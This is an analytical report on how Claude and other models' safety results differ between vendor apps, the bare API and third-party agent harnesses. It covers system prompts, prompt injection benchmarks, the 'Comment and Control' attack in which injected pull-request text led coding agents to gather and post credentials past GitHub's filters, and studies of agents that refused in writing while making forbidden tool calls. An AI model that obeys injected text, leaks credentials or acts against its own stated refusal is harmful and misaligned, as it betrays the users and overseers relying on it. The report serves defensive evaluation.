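Some of the gap between the claude.ai and API scores may come from thinking, which was on in all of the claude.ai runs but only some of the API runs. Anthropic does not say how it weighted the API runs with and without thinking. If they counted equally, thinking could explain the whole gap only if Opus 5 scored 90% with it and 48% without it on self-harm, and 99% and 73% on child safety. Differences that large would be surprising, but it is quite possible that thinking explains part of the gap. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, most of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 without a system prompt came from the runs with thinking off, so results can differ between the two settings.

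The September card for Fable 5.1 avoids this problem because Anthropic offers that model only with thinking on, both over the API and in the app. Fable 5.1 still scored lower over the API than on claude.ai, with 94.67% against 99.53% on single harmful requests, 84% (± 6) against 100% in multi-turn child safety, and 60% (± 14) against 94% (± 7) on self-harm. Fable 5.1 is a different model, so these scores cannot show how much thinking contributed to the Opus 5 gap, but they make it hard to argue that thinking was the main cause.

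Anthropic's production probes and monitoring cannot explain the gap either, because Anthropic left them out of both columns. A live API product may therefore do better than the API column shows. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the layered safeguards it would apply to the API in production reduced some of the weaknesses found in multi-turn testing.

The claude.ai column may overstate how much the system prompt improves safety. Anthropic found weaknesses during testing, revised the prompt to fix them before launch, and published scores for a near-final version. If those scores come from the same scenarios that exposed the weaknesses, they partly measure how well the prompt fits the test. The benefit may be smaller for real users, whose conversations don't follow a test specification.

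The API column has a different drawback, because it shows scores without a system prompt and almost every product has one. A product could be less safe than the API scores suggest. For example, a hotel assistant whose prompt covers only bookings could handle a suicidal guest worse than the bare model would. In several areas, Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures clustered in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. An operator of a role-play app sets up that kind of frame in its own system prompt, before the user has typed anything.

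### What Anthropic put in its prompt

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai prompt to address its reviewers' findings. For conversations about self-harm, it told Claude not to suggest techniques that involve physical discomfort, not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, and to keep replies concise where appropriate. It also emphasised that Claude cannot diagnose mental health conditions and should point people to licensed professionals.

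In conversations about eating disorders, the main problem was that Opus 5 often calculated calorie totals and body mass index to persuade people that they were eating too little. Specialists advise against this because it draws attention to the figures. Anthropic reports that several of the self-harm changes improved these replies too. It also kept an instruction to refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the helpline that Claude might otherwise name has closed.

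Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the version of November 9. It lists holding ice cubes and snapping rubber bands among the techniques that Claude should not suggest. Once a person shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation, even to help. Under the stricter child safety rules, Claude should refuse if it notices that it is reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable. This rule is aimed at the failure in the grooming example, where the model assumed good intent.

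The prompt's wording may also explain why the election scores did not change. It covers children and self-harm at length and in specific terms, but its passages on politics are mostly about balance. The election scenarios test other things, such as cloning an official's voice or targeting voters by psychological profile. Scores do change when Anthropic's political instructions match the test. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to end a persuasive piece by presenting opposing views. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases over the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the prompt calls for even-handedness.

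A system prompt can also reduce unwanted behaviour that its writers did not have in mind. Fable 5.1 became more likely to comment on the health of users who shared pictures of their bodies. The existing prompt reduced this behaviour on claude.ai, even though Anthropic added nothing about eating disorders to it for that release.

Anthropic advises API developers to match the safeguards in its own system prompt, though the advice varies a little by topic. For child safety, it applies wherever "minors or bad actors may be present", which, taken literally, covers almost any product open to the public. Where users may be in distress, Anthropic also asks for "robust mitigations", and for products that people with eating problems may use, it suggests additional safeguards beyond the prompt. It repeated the advice on child safety and distress with Fable 5.1. But Anthropic sets no score for judging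 whether another prompt is comparable, so each developer has to decide that alone.

### Does copying the prompt restore the result?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a developer sends the claude.ai prompt over the API and repeats Anthropic's measurements. Sending the prompt would plausibly reproduce most of the benefit. Anthropic tested the same weights in both columns and kept its production filters out of both, so the known differences are the prompt and, for Opus 5, the thinking setting, which a developer can reproduce. But the developer would have to send the whole prompt. Anthropic has not published results for parts of it, so a developer who uses only the passages on wellbeing cannot tell how much of the benefit those passages provide.

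The available prompt also differs somewhat from the one Anthropic tested. The November version came out more than three months after the Opus 5 card and mentions later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has clearly edited it since. A deployer who copied it would be using the current prompt, while the card's scores are for an older one.

On claude.ai, Anthropic may also insert reminders, separate from the system prompt, into a conversation when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. One of them, attached to the user's message, helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, where the bare model does worst. A deployer who pastes the prompt into another product gets a description of these reminders but not the software that sends them. Anthropic does not mention the reminders when describing its two test configurations, so they may or may not have contributed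 to the claude.ai scores. A deployer could write a similar reminder, but would then be testing its own version rather than Anthropic's.

Some of the prompt's instructions would be wrong in other deployments. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, and its prompt has Claude assume that the user is a capable adult unless it suspects otherwise. A homework helper for schools needs the opposite assumption. The eating disorder helpline in the prompt is American. The prompt also tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions when it suspects a mental health crisis, but a nurse on a triage line may be required to ask them. Anthropic seems undecided about this, because its reviewers counted it as an improvement that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts.

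A sensible deployer will therefore edit the prompt and add instructions for its own product, which in an agent may also conflict with the harness's instructions. The result is a new configuration, so the claude.ai score does not carry over to it. Anthropic's wording is still a better starting point than writing a prompt from scratch, because it addresses failures the company observed.

### A gap that changes with each model

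Later cards broadly confirm the pattern, but the size of the gap varies a lot. A comparison of three models from 2026 shows that it has grown on single-turn requests.

| Model | Harmful replies, API | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

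The bare model now refuses fewer benign requests and answers more harmful ones. More of the restraint now seems to come from the system prompt, whether or not Anthropic intended this. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, and says it deliberately grades this test conservatively. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose and then explained how to inject more safely, an answer that a needle exchange might want but a school would not. Many of the replies that failed actively discouraged drug use.

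Models can rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Opus 5 gave fewer harmful replies than Fable 5.1 over the API, but about three times as many on claude.ai. The claude.ai column is therefore a poor guide for choosing between them for an API product with a short prompt.

The gap can also change for a single model. In the July card, Fable 5 scored 98.51% on single harmful requests on claude.ai and 96% on self-harm conversations. In the September card, it scored 99.54% and 100%, while its API scores were unchanged. The ratio of API failures to claude.ai failures on single requests therefore rose from about 2 to nearly 7. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations. A newer system prompt could also be a cause, because Fable 5's needless refusals on claude.ai went up too, as they would under stricter instructions.

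Training can also close the gap between the API and claude.ai. Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% for political even-handedness over the API and 95.7% on claude.ai. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports 97.9% and 99.0%, so API customers now get nearly all of the benefit from the model itself. On multi-turn election conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 99% over the API and 98% on claude.ai, so the system prompt had no visible benefit. Opus 5.5 is closer to the older pattern. It scored 95.64% on disordered eating over the API, slightly worse than Opus 5, but on claude.ai the two were within the margin of error. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's child safety and mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

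These differences matter most when a company upgrades its model. Suppose it moves from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 and keeps a system prompt that doesn't mention safety. If that prompt has no more effect than an empty one, the company's rate of harmful replies to requests like those in Anthropic's tests would roughly double, from 2.54% to 5.33%. The same upgrade would cut the rate on claude.ai by more than half.

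## How much resistance to prompt injection stays with the vendor's products

A deployer can copy the chat prompt that Anthropic publishes, but copying text won't reproduce the separate detectors that provide much of the protection against prompt injection in Anthropic's agent products.

In some products, Anthropic offers auto mode, which combines probes that inspect tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, the hidden text in the email example would have to get past the probes, get the model to follow it, and lead to a tool call that the classifier allows.

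Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, because one works on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. If each missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But an attack that resembles ordinary work throughout could get past both, so the real share may be higher. Auto mode also misses some cases in which the model oversteps without any attacker. Anthropic's engineers report that it catches about 83% of this overeager behaviour in Claude Code.

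### The browser test

For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested four models in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training. Each contained an attack, and the attacker had ten attempts per environment. A program checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the hostile text, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never open a poisoned page. It ran the models in the Claude Cowork harness, both with auto mode and with the added safeguards off. These are the results with thinking on:

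| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

With auto mode on, the four models perform almost identically. The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one success in 1,290 attempts. With the safeguards off, an attack on Opus 4.8 was about 34 times as likely to succeed as one on Sonnet 5. A company that used the auto mode results to choose between these two models for its own browsing agent would have no reason to prefer either, and could easily pick the one that attackers hijacked in 81 scenarios over the one they hijacked in 9. The gap can also matter inside a vendor's service if a filter passes a request to an older fallback model that is easier to hijack.

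A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 5 at hacking, but it was about 32 times as easy to hijack in this test. It may also have been less resistant than the earlier Mythos Preview. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from the Opus 4.8 card, published in May, in which Mythos Preview had a rate of 5.9%. The rate for Opus 4.8 is the same in both cards, which suggests that Anthropic had not changed the test. If so, Mythos 5 was five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview, and customers using auto mode would not have noticed.

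With safeguards on, however, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.5% in the May card to 0.08% in July. Since its rate without safeguards had not changed, the improvement probably came from the safeguards. A vendor can strengthen its own product this way without changing the model, but a deployer who runs the same model elsewhere does not benefit.

Many Cowork users fit neither column, because Anthropic always runs probes in Cowork, even when auto mode is off. It removed them for this test only so it could compare the raw model with the safest configuration. Anthropic gives no browser result for probes alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the protection comes from the classifier. A deployer with its own browsing agent is closer to the column without safeguards, but those runs also used Cowork's harness.

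After the card came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero as a major result, but specified that it applied to Anthropic's own software. Within that software, the zero applies only to the browser.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an injection that made Claude Code in auto mode run an attacker's code while it was checking a third-party library for security flaws. The affected models included Sonnet 5, which had a perfect browser score with auto mode on.

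### Coding and computer use

For the other two settings, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. In coding, it had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, it practised directly on the 14 test cases. The brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

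| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes on | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 0.25% (1/14) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% (8/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.39% (1/14) | 0.43% (1/14) |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% (7/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 1.46% (4/14) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% (6/40) | 0.13% (5/40) | 6.04% (7/14) | 3.82% (7/14) |
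| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% (38/40) | 4.11% (26/40) | 6.21% (9/14) | 3.75% (9/14) |

An average success rate per attempt can mislead because it hides differences between scenarios. In Opus 5's computer-use test, with thinking on and no safeguards, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance, each scenario would have had about a 66% chance of being broken, and Shade would have broken about nine. A deployer's risk is much higher than the average suggests if its product resembles the broken scenario, and may be almost zero otherwise.

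The number of failed scenarios rises with the number of attempts. Opus 5 failed in 11 of 129 browser scenarios after ten attempts each and in 13 of 40 coding scenarios after 200, so these figures do not show that coding is the more dangerous setting.

Probes helped more in coding than in computer use. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded by about 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. The number of computer-use scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance, and an attacker who kept trying still got through in more than half of the scenarios. VentureBeat had described a similar weakness in the card for Opus 4.6. For Opus 5 without thinking, the computer-use rate rose slightly with probes on, but Anthropic points out that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

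The models' ranking also depends on the setting. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rates in the browser and in coding, but it did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in computer use. Turning thinking off made Opus 4.8 more than twice as vulnerable in coding but lowered its attack success rate in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%. A deployer should therefore look for the results that match its own setting and should not assume that more reasoning makes an agent safer.

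Anthropic considers these tests deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's September card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant.

### Comparing vendors

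The Gray Swan benchmark is the card's only prompt injection test that compares Claude with other companies' models. Gray Swan built it together with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The attacks came from people competing to hijack leading models, and the benchmark keeps those that worked well across different models.

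Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The lowest rate for a model from another company was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% for Sol to 43.9% for Luna.

Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards but tested its rivals through public endpoints, which may have filters. Any filters would make those models look more resistant than their weights alone, so Claude's lead at the model level could be larger than the figures suggest. For a buyer, the figures for Sol and Opus 5 don't describe the same kind of product, because Sol's may already include protection that comes with the API, while Opus 5's includes none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also at a disadvantage because competitors had developed the attacks against that model, and Anthropic says Gemini's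 result is not directly comparable.

The benchmark also replays a fixed set of attacks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that such sets can give false confidence, since a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

Comparing the vendors' system cards doesn't settle how much resistance to prompt injection stays with their products. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score where higher is better. Another VentureBeat article, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, found no quantified results for prompt injection in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

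### One family of attacks on three vendors' agents

Many software teams run agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as someone reporting a problem (an issue) or proposing a change (a pull request). According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), these agents commonly hold a GitHub token, a credential for acting on the repository, and any account can trigger many of them by opening an issue.

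In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) reports that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case, an outsider's text entered the agent's prompt through a pull request or issue. The agent then used its own tools to collect credentials and posted them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them.

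The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. Copilot needed a maintainer to assign it the issue, but the maintainer could not see the harmful part on the page. GitHub had also added protections around Copilot that filtered credentials out of the agent's commands, scanned for secrets and restricted network traffic, but Guan got past all three. The network restriction failed for much the same reason as Cowork's filter, because it allowed traffic to a service the agent needed, in this case GitHub.

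Anthropic's tool put the title of a pull request in the prompt, although the company advises keeping third-party text in tool results. The model's resistance to prompt injection depends partly on following that advice.

Only some repositories were at risk, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks. Some teams change this default because their agents need the credentials.

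Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. It blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation, but Guan points out that another command could do the same job. Guan said in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google had added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

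Anthropic may have warned customers beforehand. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* attributes the statement that the review tool was "not hardened against prompt injection" to the Opus 4.7 system card. Tsiklauri (2026), in *Comment and Control*, paraphrases the same warning but attributes it to a system card for Claude Code. Anthropic also gives the warning in the tool's README, *Claude Code Security Review*, and tells users to review only trusted pull requests. A deployer who had read only the model's injection rates would have missed the warning, so each tool's documentation deserves as much attention as the model's card.

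The problem extends well beyond three products. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for such weaknesses automatically, and found 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack. These workflows involved 15 widely used Actions, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, so attackers can often study the deployment in advance, contrary to Anthropic's assumption about typical attackers. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported further flaws in the three vendors' agents. The vendors released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

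Small configuration choices can decide whether an attack succeeds. *GitInject* (2026) examines an attack that reads a GitHub token from a file. The attack failed against one Claude-based reviewer, and it could not start against a Gemini-based assistant whose settings kept the token off the disk.

### What an outside developer can obtain or rebuild

The simplest way to get auto mode is to use an Anthropic product that includes it, such as Claude Code. A company with its own harness has to build substitutes. If Anthropic's probes read the model's internal activations, as probes often do, API customers cannot copy them, because the API does not expose activations. They can instead have a smaller model screen each tool result, as Anthropic's developer guide recommends. Anthropic's engineers prefer to screen results before the agent reads them, because after a successful attack the log may contain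 only an authorised request. But a customer's own screen will not miss the same attacks as Anthropic's probes, so the reductions reported in the Opus 5 card do not apply to it.

A developer can also check each tool call before the harness carries it out, as auto mode's classifier does. Some checks don't need a model. For example, an email assistant could block all messages to addresses outside the company, however persuasive the hidden text was.

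PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two other components that Microsoft offers: Prompt Shields, which works with Microsoft's cloud security service, and spotlighting, a technique for isolating untrusted text from the rest of the prompt. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent and aims to block indirect injections with fixed rules instead of detection.

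Asking a person to approve each action is easy to add but unreliable. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. It then added a sandbox that allows changes only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic has open-sourced the sandbox, so other developers can use it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation makes users responsible for reviewing proposed commands, but an unattended GitHub job has nobody to review them.

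For GitHub agents, *GitInject* recommends keeping the token off the disk and letting only project members or owners trigger the agent. Guan advises listing the few tools an agent may use, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some. Agents that keep memory between sessions need an extra check at startup, since an injection saved in a memory file returns every time the agent loads the file.

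Fendley and colleagues identify three conditions that together make a workflow vulnerable to hijacking: an attacker's text reaches the prompt, credentials are available while the agent runs, and the agent can both read and disclose them. A developer can often remove one of these conditions without knowing the model's attack success rate. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports has to read strangers' text, but it rarely needs a credential that can change the code. A separate job that never reads the reports can hold that credential.

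## Whether different agent software changes how safely the model behaves

A developer who builds an agent outside the vendor's products loses the vendor's probes and runs the model in a different harness. If changing the harness rarely affects how the model behaves, a safety score from a direct API call is a fair guide to how safely an agent built on the same model will behave.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested this by putting the same questions to six models with and without a harness. The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four sources:

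- BBQ asks about short passages and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes when a passage does not contain the answer.
- TruthfulQA checks whether the model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined, check whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful.
- A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

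### Three harness designs

The baseline was a single API call. In the ReAct (reasoning and acting) design, the model wrote down a thought, chose an action and read the result, repeating this up to five times. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that could search only the prompt. In the multi-agent design, another copy of the model checked the draft answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the original could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, each seeing only its own sub-question, and a final call combined the answers.

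The table shows the share of safe answers over the direct API and how many percentage points each harness added or removed.

| Benchmark | Direct API | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
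| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras set a 2-point equivalence margin in advance. On average, ReAct and multi-agent fell within it, while map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The averages for ReAct and multi-agent are less reassuring than they look. Only four of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark met the margin. The multi-agent average combines a large loss on bias with a gain on misconceptions. Most of the loss on bias came from excess caution. The critic pushed the models towards saying they could not tell, so accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. Only about a quarter of ReAct runs included a tool call, so ReAct had little chance to change anything, and its result is weak evidence about agents that take dozens of actions.

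### Why splitting the task lowered the scores

Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the workers' prompts. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that asked a model to split the question, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to workers. The workers therefore answered an open-ended question, and the final call had to fit their answers to the options.

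To measure the effect of the lost options, Gringras restored them to every worker's prompt and ran 200 bias and misconception questions on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers over the direct API and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss and Llama 4 recovered none. Lost options therefore explain most of the decline for some models, but something else also contributes.

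Part of the decline may also come from how it was measured. In a separate experiment with 4,400 runs, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without. Software scored the multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, while another model judged the open answers, so the gap mixes a change in behaviour with a change in scoring.

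Few products ask multiple-choice questions, but a harness that drops answer options could also drop a patient's age or a rule about confidential data. Whether it does depends on the implementation. In a small pilot with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lost only 4. The LangChain version also showed its workers the original question.

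The harness's internal instructions can also affect results. Gringras compared chains that made the same four calls but used different review instructions. Minimal instructions changed accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points in every model. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 19 points.

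### Small averages, large individual changes

Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy result barely changed, but two models' results changed substantially on the same questions. Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% through the direct API to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A buyer comparing direct API scores would have expected Opus to resist a user's opinions more than four times as often as Llama 4, but under map-reduce the two rates were almost equal.

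Gringras offers a possible explanation. When Opus split up a question, its sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Answers were more sycophantic when this happened. But Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and it does not establish the cause.

According to the same paper, harness design explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure is small mostly because of how the statistic works, so it isn't a good reason to skip testing. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so individual answers vary a lot whatever the harness. With about 74% safe answers overall, their variance is about 0.19 (0.74 × 0.26). The average safe rates for the four configurations run from 68.6% to 75.9% and have a variance of about 0.0009, roughly 0.5% of 0.19. The figure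 can therefore be this low even when the worst configuration gives one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions than the best. It also averages over models, so Opus's loss and Llama's gain largely cancel out. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst configurations was 47.5 points.

Changing the harness can change a model's results on individual cases even when its average stays about the same. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which measures task success and not safety, compared Qwen in two harnesses on 570 cases. The success rates were not clearly different, but Qwen succeeded in only one of the harnesses on 134 cases, 75 in one and 59 in the other. Some of that difference is chance, since an agent may get different results on the same case even in the same harness. Still, a deployer whose product handles a narrow range of cases could get much better or worse results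 than the average.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would tell the models apart if the benchmarks and harnesses changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the plausible range ran from 0 (useless) to 0.88 (very good), which is too wide to support a decision about deployment.

The experiment has other limits. It covers fairly mild safety properties and leaves out weapons knowledge, hacking and deception. The harnesses were simple, with no memory or outside search. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses for ReAct and multi-agent are no longer statistically significant. Subtler effects of building the software with Opus could remain, so Gringras calls for an independent replication.

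### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

An agent can also do harm through its tool calls, which Gringras's benchmarks did not score. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote the prompts in matched sets, each presenting the same request as plain chat and with tools available, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe.

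Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matching tool version. Command R's figure is low only because it rarely called a tool. It did so on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions also named particular tools, so both the wording and the available actions changed.

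The team also found a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no tool call at all.

A model can even refuse a request in writing while making tool calls to carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in scenarios from six regulated fields and collected 17,420 results. In one drug-industry scenario, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while its tool calls queried and exported the forbidden data. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026)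 similarly found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A deployer who monitors only the agent's replies would count all of these cases as refusals.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compares four GPT models with and without five harnesses built for scientific research. It tests them with 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, for example more toxic, and with an automated adaptive attack. The table shows how often the requests succeeded for some of these combinations.

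| Harness | GPT-5.2, plain request | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 38% | 8% |

The STELLA harness looks harmless for GPT-5.2 if one tests only plain requests. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, did no worse on plain requests in any of the five harnesses than without one. But under the adaptive attack, every harness made GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna easier to misuse. For GPT-5.2, however, the CACTUS harness lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 56% of requests to 36%.

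Each of the 50 requests counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 2% to 60% is too large to be chance. The team ran the adaptive attack only once and used GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, to judge the replies. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of each harness is responsible. *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of everyday agents, has the same limitation, because switching harness changes the prompt, tools and runtime together.

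### Safety and harness instructions in one prompt

One likely cause is the system prompt, which contains both safety instructions and the harness's working instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a base prompt on its own and with a few added sentences that either reminded the model to check that each action was authorised or told it to call tools proactively. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with the base prompt, 73% with the safety reminder and 16% with the instruction to call tools proactively. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 80%, 95% and 74%.

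Claude scored high largely because it used no tools in 74% of runs with the base prompt. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Claude's advantage may therefore be much smaller in products that cannot work without tools.

Safety reminders also helped in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, but the effect varied by model. Reminders reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Both experiments varied the prompt's wording but not its length, so they do not show whether a safety instruction becomes less effective in a very long system prompt.

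Tests of coding agents show what happens when the instructions conflict. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses on 212 risky tasks, such as installing a malicious software package. Programs checked whether harm had occurred. Each task had a matching harmless version, and the risky task counted only if the agent completed the harmless one in all four attempts, so that agents would not seem safe just because they were incompetent. The table shows the share of those risky tasks on which the agent caused harm at least once in four runs.

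| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |

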